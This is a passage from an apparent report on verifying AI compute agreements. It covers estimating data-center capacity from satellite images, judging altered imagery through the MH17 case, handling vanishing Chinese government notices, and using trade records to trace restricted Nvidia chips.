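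Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because many such sites could jointly carry out a large training run. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 5,000 chips would need about 7.5 MW. That is well below the minimum of 50 to 100 MW that the Federation of American Scientists sets for its method, which excludes smaller sites because they can fit into ordinary commercial buildings.

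Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that the massive chillers frontier data centers need are hard to hide. This is true of most big sites, but Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. A government that wanted to hide a data center might still accept the extra cost, and nobody has tested the method against a government trying to hide one.

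Epoch AI's data center directory opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with 44%. As of December 3, 2026, the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total, which Epoch AI derives from its estimates of chip sales, is also uncertain.

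Between about 20% and 70% of the world's AI compute is therefore outside the directory. Much of it may be in unremarkable places, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and has limited coverage of sites under 100 MW. A site's absence from the directory is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity would not show who is using it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud providers, and the arrangements for a given site are often secret. Cottier and Bye think the Horinger campus probably serves a variety of users. They infer that much of it is specialised for AI because Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Officials told EFE that more than 80% of the Horinger area's computing serves Beijing, some 400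 kilometres away. Overhead images cannot confirm or refute this claim because it concerns data traffic.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that in images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned. This could help check an estimate of how many chips a hall can hold, though the owner may not fill every row.

Images also don't show how heavily the chips are used. An analyst can see that a fan is moving but not how fast. ABC Color cites an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that chips in China's computing centers are in use less than 30% of the time on average. A campus at that level could have the same cooling towers, substation and cars outside as one running a large training job around the clock.

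## Altered and synthetic satellite images

Epoch AI gets its satellite images from commercial operators and a free public archive, so it has little reason to suspect that anyone altered them on the way. An AI verification body might also receive images from governments with a stake in its findings. Governments with such a stake supplied images after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board.

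Four days later, Russia's defence ministry published six satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian forces had placed Buk launchers, tracked vehicles that fire anti-aircraft missiles, within range of the airliner. Ukraine's security service called the pictures fakes on July 30, and on August 1 the ministry replied with its own analysis and a sharper copy of one picture. It later insisted that the pictures were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time".

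Bellingcat examined five of the six in two reports in 2015. The table compares the ministry's dates with the dates Bellingcat arrived at.

| Picture | Ministry's date | What the ministry said it showed | Bellingcat's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | July 14 | Radars at a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk | Before July 2 |
| 3 | July 14 | A Buk launcher at the same base | May 31 to June 17 |
| 4 | July 17 | The base with the launcher gone | June 1 to June 18 |
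| 5 | July 17 | Two launchers in a field near Zaroshchenske | No later than July 14 |
| 6 | July 18 | The same field, now empty | No later than July 15 |

### Plants, soil and an oil leak

Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) compared the ministry's pictures with dated Google Earth images of the same places.

In Picture 3, a path runs through a patch of vegetation at the edge of the base. The path is visible in Google Earth imagery from June 19 but not from May 30. The soil beside it, however, still has the pattern seen on May 30 and lacks the lines that had appeared by June 19. The picture therefore seems to have been taken between those two dates, about a month before the date the ministry gave.

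A leaking vehicle helped put Picture 4 in sequence. The vehicle had no pool beside it on May 30, a small one in Picture 3, a larger one in Picture 4 and a much larger one on June 19. A growing pool shows the order of the images even if nobody knows how fast the vehicle was leaking.

The dating of Pictures 5 and 6 is less certain. Bellingcat relied on soil markings in the field. The markings in Picture 6 match Google Earth images from July 16 and September 13, but those in Picture 5 do not. Bellingcat also noted dark patches that had faded by July 16. Bare soil darkens when it is wet, so a patch could fade and then darken again after rain. Bellingcat still described its conclusion as beyond a doubt.

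### A second satellite on the same morning

Google Earth had no image of the base from July 17, so Bellingcat's readers donated money to buy one from DigitalGlobe, an American satellite company. The investigators published the image's catalogue number, which let anyone who doubted their copy order the same scene.

DigitalGlobe's satellite photographed the base at 11:08 local time. The Russian ministry stamped Picture 4 with 11:32 but gave no time zone. Moscow was an hour ahead of Kyiv, so according to its stamp, Picture 4 was taken 24 minutes after DigitalGlobe's image if the ministry used Kyiv time, or 36 minutes before it if the ministry used Moscow time.

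Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five discrepancies. The most obvious is that the launcher missing from Picture 4 is present in the American image. This alone is not conclusive, because the launcher could have driven off and returned within half an hour. Bellingcat thought this very unlikely, since separatists surrounded the base and had captured two soldiers the day before, when they went to a nearby town for supplies. Later photographs also showed the launcher damaged and rusting, though nobody could date them exactly.

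The other discrepancies are harder to explain. The ministry's pictures show worn patches of grass that are absent from the American image and from Google Earth images of July 2 and July 21, but match an image from May 30. Other vehicles in the yard are where they were in April and May. If the ministry's dates are right, the grass must have worn away after July 2 and recovered within days, and the vehicles must have returned briefly to their spring positions.

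Bellingcat ruled out an honest mistake about the dates because the ministry had insisted that they were accurate. This shows that the ministry stood by the dates after others had challenged them, but not who first misdated the pictures or whether that person knew the dates were wrong. A verification body could reject such images without deciding whether the misdating was deliberate, and that would usually be wise.

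An analyst can also check whether a satellite was in the right place to take an image. Orbits are predictable, so she can calculate the direction and angle from which a satellite could have seen a site at the stated time. Marco Langbroek, who tracks satellites, did this for the MH17 pictures and testified before the Dutch parliament. According to a reader's comment that quotes his result under a later analysis, the satellite could only have seen the field obliquely, at 45 to 57.5 degrees above the horizontal, and the launchers in the picture do not appear to fit that view.

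The same check would work well on a data center, because in an oblique image the top of a tall building is shifted away from its base. The shift equals the building's height divided by the tangent of the viewing angle. A 20-metre building would show a shift of 20 metres at 45 degrees and about 13 metres at 57.5 degrees. If the roof appeared directly over the foundations, the image would be suspect unless the satellite had been directly overhead. The check depends on identifying the satellite correctly.

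### Tests on the file itself

Bellingcat also examined the picture files, which it downloaded from the ministry's own website, so no blogger or newspaper could have changed them. The metadata of Pictures 4 and 5 showed that someone had saved both with Adobe Photoshop CS5. This proves little, because the ministry had openly added labels and boxes and would have needed a similar program to do so.

Its more contentious test was error-level analysis. JPEG, a common image format, discards detail each time someone saves a file, to keep the file small. The analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each part changes. An object pasted in from another file may have been compressed a different number of times from its surroundings, so it may stand out on the map.

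In Picture 4, the clouds at the left and right edges differed from the ground between them. Bellingcat attributed the difference on the left partly to a change in brightness and contrast, but could not explain the difference on the right this way. It found no such difference in a Google Earth image of a similar cloud, and concluded that someone had probably added clouds to hide features that would have dated the picture. In Picture 5, the launchers stood out from the soil.

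Jens Kriese, a professional image analyst, told the German magazine Der Spiegel that the analysis was "nothing more than reading tea leaves", because error-level analysis gives no clear result and the conclusion always depends on the person interpreting it. The criticism is fair, since sharp edges and smooth surfaces respond differently to compression even in an unaltered photograph, and one reference cloud is a small sample. But it does not apply to the evidence from the grass and the parked vehicles.

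A year later, Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, repeated the examination with Tungstène, a more sophisticated forensic program. Its filters map compression, random image noise, sharpness and groups of identical pixels. The team concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added the left-hand cloud, and had more than likely altered the right-hand one. In the picture of the field, the noise around the launchers looked more like the noise in the labels the ministry had added than the noise in the ground.

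The study used better tools, but its confirmation was only partly independent because one of its filters works much like error-level analysis. The other filters measure different properties, but all of them ran on the same poor copies. The files on the foreign ministry's website also had less metadata than those on the defence ministry's.

Some of the results also have a partly innocent explanation. The defence ministry said it had blurred the field to hide the resolution of its satellite. Blurring only the ground would make the vehicles sharper and noisier than their surroundings, even if they had been there all along. Dill and colleagues accepted that the changes could range from sharpening real launchers to pasting in launchers from another photograph. They concluded that the picture was worthless as evidence either way, and asked Russia to give investigators the unaltered originals.

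Critics attacked this study too. Consortium News' *MH-17* (2016) objected that the analysts had no special expertise in photographic forensics beyond having bought the software. *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (Parry 2016) quotes Neal Krawetz, founder of the website Bellingcat had used for its error-level maps, calling the report "outright fraud". Krawetz knows the field, but the quoted words contain no technical argument that a reader could check.

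The MH17 pictures suggest that a verification body should give more weight to comparisons with other images of the same place than to forensic tests of the image file. Anyone can check whether a patch of grass was worn on a certain day, but few people can judge a noise map, and those few may disagree. The forensic tests are still useful for deciding which parts of an image to question.

### How the courts treated the images

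On November 17, 2022, a Dutch court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of causing the crash and murdering those on board. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov. EJIL:Talk! (2022), an international law blog, notes that nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

According to The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges found that Russian authorities had repeatedly presented material that turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering, though they did not specify which items in that passage. The finding mattered because Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, had calculated that the missile came from near Zaroshchenske, the area of the field in Picture 5.

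The judges said that Almaz-Antey's link to a government with this record weakened its evidence but did not make its findings worthless. They therefore asked whether the company had explained its methods clearly enough for others to check. Dutch and Belgian experts agreed that it had not, and the judges gave its calculation no weight. This seems a sensible way for a verification body to treat a government that has submitted a false image before, because the body can demand more from the next submission without refusing to look at it.

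The court used many kinds of evidence, including satellite images in a supporting role, to locate the launch in a farm field near Pervomaiskyi. Compared with an image from July 16, images from July 20 and 21 showed a new dark triangular patch in one corner of the field and new tracks more than three metres wide, similar to those of a Buk. The judges said only that these changes "may indicate" a launch between those dates.

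They gave more weight to photographs of the smoke trail. A man had taken some from his balcony in Torez. He testified, the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined his camera and memory card, and the Dutch weather service checked the time. Two more photographs, taken from Snizhne by an unidentified photographer, came from the internet. Each set gave only a direction, but the two lines crossed slightly west of Pervomaiskyi. The anonymous photographs were useful because they agreed with photographs of known origin taken from another place.

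Some of the accused in the MH17 trial suggested outside court that the images and recordings against them were fabricated. The judges found it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so much evidence of different types so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. Phone-mast records, for example, matched the route on which people had filmed the launcher. The court had also ordered experts to further examine a video and a photograph of the launcher, and they found no manipulation. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) describes how the James Martin Center had earlier run the image-forensics software Tungstène on photographs of the launcher and the smoke trail as well as on Russia's satellite pictures. A verification body should also apply the same tests to images from both sides of a dispute.

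In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the downing of Flight MH17, in a case brought by the Netherlands and Ukraine. The Hague judges' response to the forgery claims was similar to that court's 2022 ruling in the same case on a photograph alleged to be fake.

### Generated images

Whoever altered the MH17 pictures needed only ordinary editing software. Image generators now let people without editing skills make more convincing changes. Many are diffusion models, which developers build by adding random noise to real images step by step and training a neural network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it in stages until a new image appears. The user guides the result with a written description, a map or an existing photograph.

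A fully invented satellite image is fairly easy to expose, because its roads and rivers will not match the real place. The greater danger is a real image in which a model has redrawn one small area. For example, someone could edit a real image of Huawei's campus at Horinger to replace the cooling equipment on one roof with bare concrete, and every road, shadow and neighbouring building would still match the reference images.

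Detectors and human analysts look for several kinds of trace:

- regular patterns, often invisible to the eye, that generators leave when they enlarge an image;
- noise that differs between one part of the image and another, or from the noise of the satellite's camera;
- shadows that point in different directions, or buildings that lean in different ways;
- inconsistencies between colour bands.

The last point applies particularly to satellite images, because many satellites also record infrared light, which people cannot see. Healthy plants reflect it strongly. A forger who supplied the full data file would have to invent infrared values that fitted every tree and roof. If the forger supplied only an ordinary colour picture, the body could ask why the rest of the data was missing.

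Detectors can mistake genuine satellite images for altered ones because ordinary processing leaves marks that can look like tampering. Operators combine a sharp black-and-white image with a blurrier colour one, stretch the result to fit a map and sometimes join several scenes together. Detectors may also miss fake images made by generators newer than those in their training data. Compressing or shrinking a file can remove the traces that detectors look for.

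Even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms if a body used it to screen many images and few of them were fake. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images are fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine images. It would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine images, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. If the fakes came from a new generator and the detector caught only half of them, it would miss five. A detector's result could justify requesting the original file, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a government of forgery.

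### Proving where an image came from

A body can avoid much of this difficulty by establishing where an image came from, for example by having the satellite operator sign each file. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, provides a format for this. The operator attaches a signed record that includes the image's hash and states who made the image and how. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so a reader could see that someone had cropped the image or added a label.

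A signature identifies who signed an image but does not prove that the signer was honest. Russia's defence ministry could have put valid signatures on its six pictures. Signing would have helped only if the satellite's ground station had signed the raw image before anyone at the ministry edited it, and the ministry had then released the signed version. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, since platforms strip signatures along with other metadata.

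If a government hands over an image that it says came from a commercial satellite, it is often simpler for the verification body to buy the same scene from the operator, using the catalogue number, and compare the two. This reveals alterations made after the operator supplied the image. To guard against a dishonest operator, the body would need an image from a second company, preferably one in a country with different interests, taken as close to the same time as possible.

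Other kinds of sensor can also help. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A cloud drawn over part of a data center in a forged image would not hide that part from radar. Metal structures usually give strong echoes, although analysts cannot count individual cooling fans in coarse radar images. Thermal images could reveal heat from a building that a doctored picture shows as empty.

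The free archives of the European Sentinel satellites make it harder to alter a site's history, because many people hold copies and a forger cannot change them all. Sentinel-2, the main source of free colour images, began operating only in 2015, too late for the MH17 investigators to use. Today a false date on a picture of a construction site would probably conflict with several free images from the following weeks. But these images are too coarse to expose the bare roof at Horinger.

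### What a state could still dispute

A government can question a foreign company's independence. For example, Russia could object that DigitalGlobe's images came from a hostile country, because the company was American. Images from operators in several countries would weaken this objection, and so would an agreement that named operators acceptable to all parties before any dispute arose.

An owner's account of a site can also rely on gaps between satellite images. The images of the Pervomaiskyi field were taken four days apart, and other evidence had to establish what happened between them. If a body has images of a data center from March and May, the owner can say that the chips arrived in April and left again. Cooling towers take longer to install than racks, so the gap matters less for buildings than for their contents.

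Secrecy is harder to deal with because governments have real reasons to conceal how much detail their satellites can capture, and the defence ministry gave such a reason for blurring the field. A party to an AI agreement might give the same reason for blurring every image it submitted, and the body could not tell legitimate blurring from an attempt to hide an edit. One solution would be to require the government to submit a hash of the original on the day of capture. If a dispute arose, the government would show the original to an examiner whom both sides trusted, and the examiner could use the hash to detect any change made after that day.

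Governments that support a finding can also withhold images. Readers of Dill and colleagues' analysis asked why the United States had not released its own imagery of the shootdown. A verification body that relied on one member's secret images would have trouble convincing the others, so it should build its public case from images anyone can buy.

Finally, a state may dispute the inquiry instead of the images, and testing the images cannot settle that dispute. After the Dutch verdict on MH17, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2022) reported the foreign ministry's complaint that the court had not properly examined why Ukraine kept its airspace open.

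## Chinese-language sources that disappear

Outsiders learn a good deal about planned Chinese data centers from notices on county government websites, but some of these notices disappear or stop loading for readers abroad. A verification body that doubts a satellite image can often buy the same scene again from the operator, but it usually cannot replace a notice this way because there may be no other copy.

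### The desert data centers

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* described a building programme that US officials apparently had not noticed. Bloomberg reporters analysed local investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and found that Chinese firms aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. The United States had restricted the sale of these chips to China since 2022.

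Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). One complex in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, accounted for about 70% of the planned computing power. The energy company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

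The documents are good evidence that these companies told officials they wanted restricted chips, but poor evidence that the chips would arrive. The companies did not explain in the documents how they would get the chips, and they declined to explain when asked. Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed, or could amass, 115,000 banned chips. US officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in the country, less than a quarter of the planned number. Construction at Yiwu was continuing, but the site would have looked much the same if the owners had later filled it with Huawei chips instead.

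Other outlets lost some of these distinctions when they retold the story. The English headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* presents a plan as a completed purchase, although the article describes the supply of chips as an open question. RCR Wireless linked the main complex to a project in Urumqi, hundreds of kilometres from Yiwu. Tom's Hardware put 80,500 chips at Yiwu, apparently by taking 70% of 115,000. That calculation is right only if every site would have the same mix of chips.

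An investigator would need the original documents to correct such errors. Nobody appears to have published a check of whether those documents are still online. If they are gone, the reporters' copies may be the best remaining evidence of their contents.

### From a plan to a rack

Later investigations used documents from more advanced stages of projects. In November 2026, Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* listed projects that Reuters had identified. The same month, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, described chips that a borrower had pledged as security for a loan. The table arranges four of these cases by how much the documents can support.

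| Document | Case | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal seeking partners | A 6.2 billion yuan center in Xianyou, Fujian, specifying H100s | Someone hopes to build it | Whether anyone will pay for it |
| Construction award with tender documents | A center in Gansu that plans to install about 3,072 H100s and H200s | A contractor has been chosen | Whether the chips have arrived |
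| Government announcement | A cluster of H800s in Wuxi, in operation by March 2025 | Officials claim that it is running | How many chips it has and who uses them |
| Loan filing with a serial number | A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Shanghai | A particular machine is in China | How it got there |

The reporters entered the serial number from the loan filing into a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and gave a model name that matched the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. The borrower could still have misstated the rack's location, but it had made a specific claim to a lender that had a reason to check.

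The H800 cluster in the Wuxi case is not in itself evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market and Chinese companies could import it legally for a time.

Missing documents are even weaker evidence that no purchase took place. The South China Morning Post reported that an earlier Reuters review of tenders for restricted chips used public databases that cover only a fraction of purchases by Chinese state entities.

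### What has become harder to read

MERICS (2024), a German research institute that studies China, reports that Chinese authorities are publishing less, particularly on sensitive subjects such as technology policy, which affects Chinese citizens as much as foreigners. It finds that they are also using regulations and technical barriers to limit what people abroad can access. MERICS links the authorities' new caution partly to foreigners' use of Chinese data, such as researchers' use of local census figures to support allegations of human-rights violations in Xinjiang.

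In April 2023, CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Several databases of company records also became harder to use from abroad starting in about 2022. Official statistics can become unavailable to readers in China too. In August 2023, China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it reached a record, then resumed in January 2024 with a new definition that excluded students. An analyst who saw only the new series might think youth unemployment had dropped.

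Supercomputers are an example closer to AI. Announcements of Chinese machines in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to US sanctions on the companies and centers involved. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 2022.

Court judgments are the best-measured example. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court began requiring courts to upload their decisions to a public website, which had more than 166 million by July 2026. Wu and Yang report in *Missing Cases in China's Courts* that the share of cases with a public judgment fell substantially from 2021, and that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021. Uploads have partly recovered since 2024.

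The courts do not systematically publish how many cases each one hears, so the project that Wu and Yang describe estimates the totals from case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order every year. If the published judgments are a fair sample, then

estimated total = m + m/k − 1

where m is the highest case number published and k is how many judgments the division published. Suppose a division has published 60 judgments and the highest number among them is 119. The estimate is 119 + 119/60 − 1, or about 120 cases, so roughly half are online. Statisticians used the same reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks.

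The researchers checked their estimates against 110 known totals and found a median error of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. The method would be less accurate if a court withheld all its judgments from the last months of a year, because the highest published number would be too low and the record would look more complete than it was.

An investigator could try something similar with data-center approvals. Chinese official documents usually carry a year and a running number, so she could estimate how many documents a county bureau had issued but not posted. She would not learn whether the missing documents concerned data centers.

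The gaps also vary by region. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often publish a much smaller share of their judgments than courts in coastal provinces. If other local records follow the same pattern, documents will be especially scarce in Xinjiang, one of the regions where Bloomberg found the desert data centers.

### Who removed the page?

A page that no longer loads may still exist, so the investigator should first try it from another network, including one in mainland China if she can do so lawfully and without endangering anyone. If the page loads there but not abroad, nobody has deleted it. If it doesn't load from any network, any of several parties could have removed it, and each leaves somewhat different traces.

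| What happened | Typical signs | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The state ordered removal | Pages on one subject vanish from several unrelated sites within days | Editors may each have acted from caution, without an order |
| The company or office that posted it took it down | Copies on other sites survive, and the rest of the publisher's site still works | An official may have asked it to |
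| A platform removed it | A notice says that the post broke the rules | The platform may have been following an order |
| Someone rebuilt the site | Old pages on many subjects fail together, and some reappear at new addresses | Staff may also have used the rebuild to drop an awkward page |

WeChat, the Chinese messaging app where many companies publish their news, shows whether a post was deleted by its author or removed by the platform. But an author may have deleted a post under pressure. In interviews for Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing*, one man said that Chinese media inevitably delete articles, since something published ten years ago can get people into trouble today. A retired lecturer described a nationwide government notice against critical articles online. Both gave only their surnames, so their accounts are hard to check.

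Some of the losses come from ordinary neglect. The New York Times (2024) reported that political pressure gives Chinese internet companies more reason to over-censor and to leave older material unarchived. Keeping old pages also costs money. China's internet regulator counted 3.9 million websites in 2023, down from 5.3 million in 2017. The blogger He Jiayan concluded in 2024 that nearly everything on the Chinese web from the 2000s had disappeared. He relied on searches for people who were well known in that decade, so he may have counted as lost some pages that survive but no longer appear in search results. Censors then deleted his essay, according to the China Media Project, but readers had already archived it.

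### What a deletion is worth

Sources may be deleted for more than one reason, as appears to have happened with Chinese court judgments. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, studied removals from a set of 42 million cases. They found that the reasons were probably overlapping and often ad hoc, including concern for the courts' image at home and abroad and relations between institutions within the party-state.

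Data-center notices can also disappear for innocent reasons. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* summarises a Reuters report that Beijing had told state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel orders for them. The government had already halted some projects, including one in a northwestern province that planned to use Nvidia chips. After such an order, a county might take down an old tender simply because it was out of date.

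A company may also delete a source to hide something from someone other than the agreement's verifiers. The owner of smuggled chips has good reason to delete a tender that names them, because US regulators might read it. The deletion does not show that the owner is breaking an AI agreement, which might permit the chips as long as the government declares them.

A deleted notice may be only weak evidence that a project is concealing a breach. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of data-center projects are concealing a breach, and that 60% of notices about those projects vanish within two years, compared with 40% of other notices. A missing notice would then raise the chance of concealment from 5% to only about 7%. A deletion can be much stronger evidence if it happens soon after an inspector starts asking questions. If 20% of notices about the projects concealing a breach vanished within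 a day of an inspector's first question, compared with 1% of other notices, a notice that vanished that quickly would raise the chance to about half.

The deletion of a notice is mainly a reason to investigate further, for example by ordering a new satellite image or asking the government for the missing document. A saved copy of the notice is much better evidence than the deletion itself. If a revised version has replaced the notice, comparing it with the saved copy may also show which detail somebody wanted to remove.

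### Saving the page and its translation

The inspector's question may cause a page to be deleted, so she should capture it when she first sees it, before she contacts the publisher or mentions the page in public. Besides the usual collection data, her log should note the country she connected from, the language her browser requested, and the time and error message of any failed attempt. Without that record, she could not later show whether a missing page had been deleted or only blocked for foreign visitors.

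She should save the Chinese text and treat any translation as her own working document. Translation errors can spread widely. MERICS notes that controversial theories about a laboratory leak of Covid-19 drew on often mistranslated Chinese online material.

Chinese verbs have no tense, which can mislead anyone tracking construction. A heading that reads, word for word, "purchase H100 servers 250 units" could describe an intention or a completed order, and the translator has to decide from the rest of the document. Notices often contain short terms that settle the question. 拟建 means that a project is proposed, 在建 that it is under construction, and 建成 that it is complete. An English summary that translates all three as "data center project" omits the project's status, which is the fact a verification body most needs.

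A translation record should therefore identify the saved file by its hash, name the translator or the software and its version, and give the date. It should keep disputed terms in Chinese beside the English, with the alternatives the translator rejected. A second reader who has not seen the first translation should check any sentence on which a finding depends. Machine translation is good enough for deciding which pages to save, but a government could fairly object to an accusation of breach based on an unchecked machine translation.

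### What this does to counts of Chinese compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* analyses a dataset that Epoch AI publishes. In March 2025 the dataset included operating AI supercomputers totalling 110,000 H100e in China and 850,000 H100e in the United States. The researchers compared their Chinese total with an estimate by the market-research firm IDC and concluded that they had found 10% to 20% of Chinese performance, similar to their coverage elsewhere. That coverage implies a Chinese total of 550,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

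Another of their checks is less reassuring, because they had found only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, compared with 20% to 37% of all H100s. Part of the difference may be because Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, so a machine can be in the dataset without its chips being identified. Some announcements also give one total for several campuses, or count server racks instead of chips. The agreement with IDC would be misleading if IDC had missed the same unannounced machines.

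Other counts err in the opposite direction. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the national-security think tank SCSP, identifies 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers. A researcher at a government-affiliated institute had already counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024, though the definitions differ. The sites whose computing power Strider and SCSP could find total more than 750 exaflops (750,000 petaflops), more than twice China's official target of 300 exaflops for 2025.

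More than half of that total belongs to data centers that owners had announced but not opened. The total also includes the maximum planned capacity of sites built in phases, even if only the first phase was running. It mixes 16-bit and 32-bit figures because the sources often did not specify which they used. The number of sites is uncertain too. The report gives it as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and its separate figures for announced and operational sites add up to 168.

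Missing pages make a count of data centers too low, and surviving plans for centers that nobody built make it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A body that kept dated captures of these pages could at least separate the two errors by marking each project as proposed, under construction or running, and noting when it last found a source for that status.

Publishing such a list could make the body lose its sources. After reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese institutions less open, Epoch AI began concealing the names of Chinese machines in its public data and rounding their figures to one significant digit. Epoch AI also removes the links and keeps the full records private, according to its *GPU clusters*. The rounding can shift a figure by a third, since 14,900 chips become 10,000 and 15,000 become 20,000. Outsiders cannot check the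 entries, though Epoch AI may share the full data with trusted researchers on request.

A verification body could give its members a little more than this by immediately publishing the hashes of its saved Chinese pages while keeping the pages sealed. It would open a file to examiners from both sides only if a government disputed a finding.

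## Trade and customs databases

A tender can show that someone wanted restricted chips, but a customs record is better evidence that a shipment moved. Exporters and importers file paperwork on both sides of a border, and trade-data vendors collect some of it into databases that subscribers can search. An investigator who finds a shipment this way may have to persuade people who cannot see the record, because her database licence may not allow her to share it.

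### An Indian drug company's servers

In the Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used records compiled by the vendors ImportGenius and NBD. They found that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The United States and the European Union restrict exports of these servers to Russia, but India does not apply their sanctions.

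The records included specifications for 998 of the servers, which contained Nvidia H100 chips. The other 113 could have had Nvidia or AMD processors, since Dell has offered the model with either. At the model's usual eight chips per server, the 998 alone would hold nearly 8,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000.

The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* reports the total value and says the buyers were two Russian trading companies. TechSpot gives an average price of $260,000 per server, which implies a total of about $289 million. The totals agree after rounding, but both probably come from the same records, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

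Shreya's history makes the trade more plausible. According to Euromaidan Press's *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024), the company started in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines and began shipping technology in September 2022. It initially worked with companies that the United States later sanctioned.

There seems to have been little official follow-up. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* (2024) reports that Shreya did not respond to the findings, though its silence is not an admission. India controls exports of some advanced chips and computers, but by November 2026 its government had not confirmed any AI chip smuggling case comparable to those in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country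 Routes*. The public evidence about Shreya therefore still rests mainly on the vendors' records.

A similar search can produce much weaker evidence if the records are less detailed. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes research by the firm WireScreen into a reseller that had advertised restricted Nvidia servers to Russian buyers. Records from the vendor 52WMB showed that the reseller had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies, but did not identify who made the processors. WireScreen said it could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips.

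### From a declaration to a database

A shipment typically reaches a paid database in five steps:

1. The exporter or its broker files a customs declaration with a description of the goods, a tariff code, a quantity, a value and the names of the parties. For goods that travel by sea, the carrier also issues a bill of lading, a receipt that lists the shipper, the recipient and the cargo.
2. The vendor obtains a copy. It may buy records from a government or get them from an intermediary, and in some cases somebody may have leaked them.
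3. The vendor cleans the records by translating descriptions, converting currencies and removing duplicates.
4. It matches company names, so that different spellings of one firm appear under a single entry.
5. A subscriber searches the result, for example for "XE9680", and downloads what she finds.

An exporter can lie about a shipment, and a vendor can later merge the records of two unrelated companies. A search for a model number will miss servers that the exporter described only as "computer equipment". Subscribers usually see only the finished entry, so they may not know how the vendor got the record or what the vendor changed.

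US customs makes cargo manifests public for ships but not for aircraft, and it lets companies ask to keep their names out of the public data. AI servers are valuable enough to send by air, so a company's absence from the public data is poor evidence that it imported nothing.

### What a tariff code covers

Governments classify goods by tariff code. Most countries use the same first six digits and add their own after that. Heading 8471 covers computers in general, so a laptop and a server full of AI chips can both fall under it. According to World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade flows, the codes it uses cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors or PCs.

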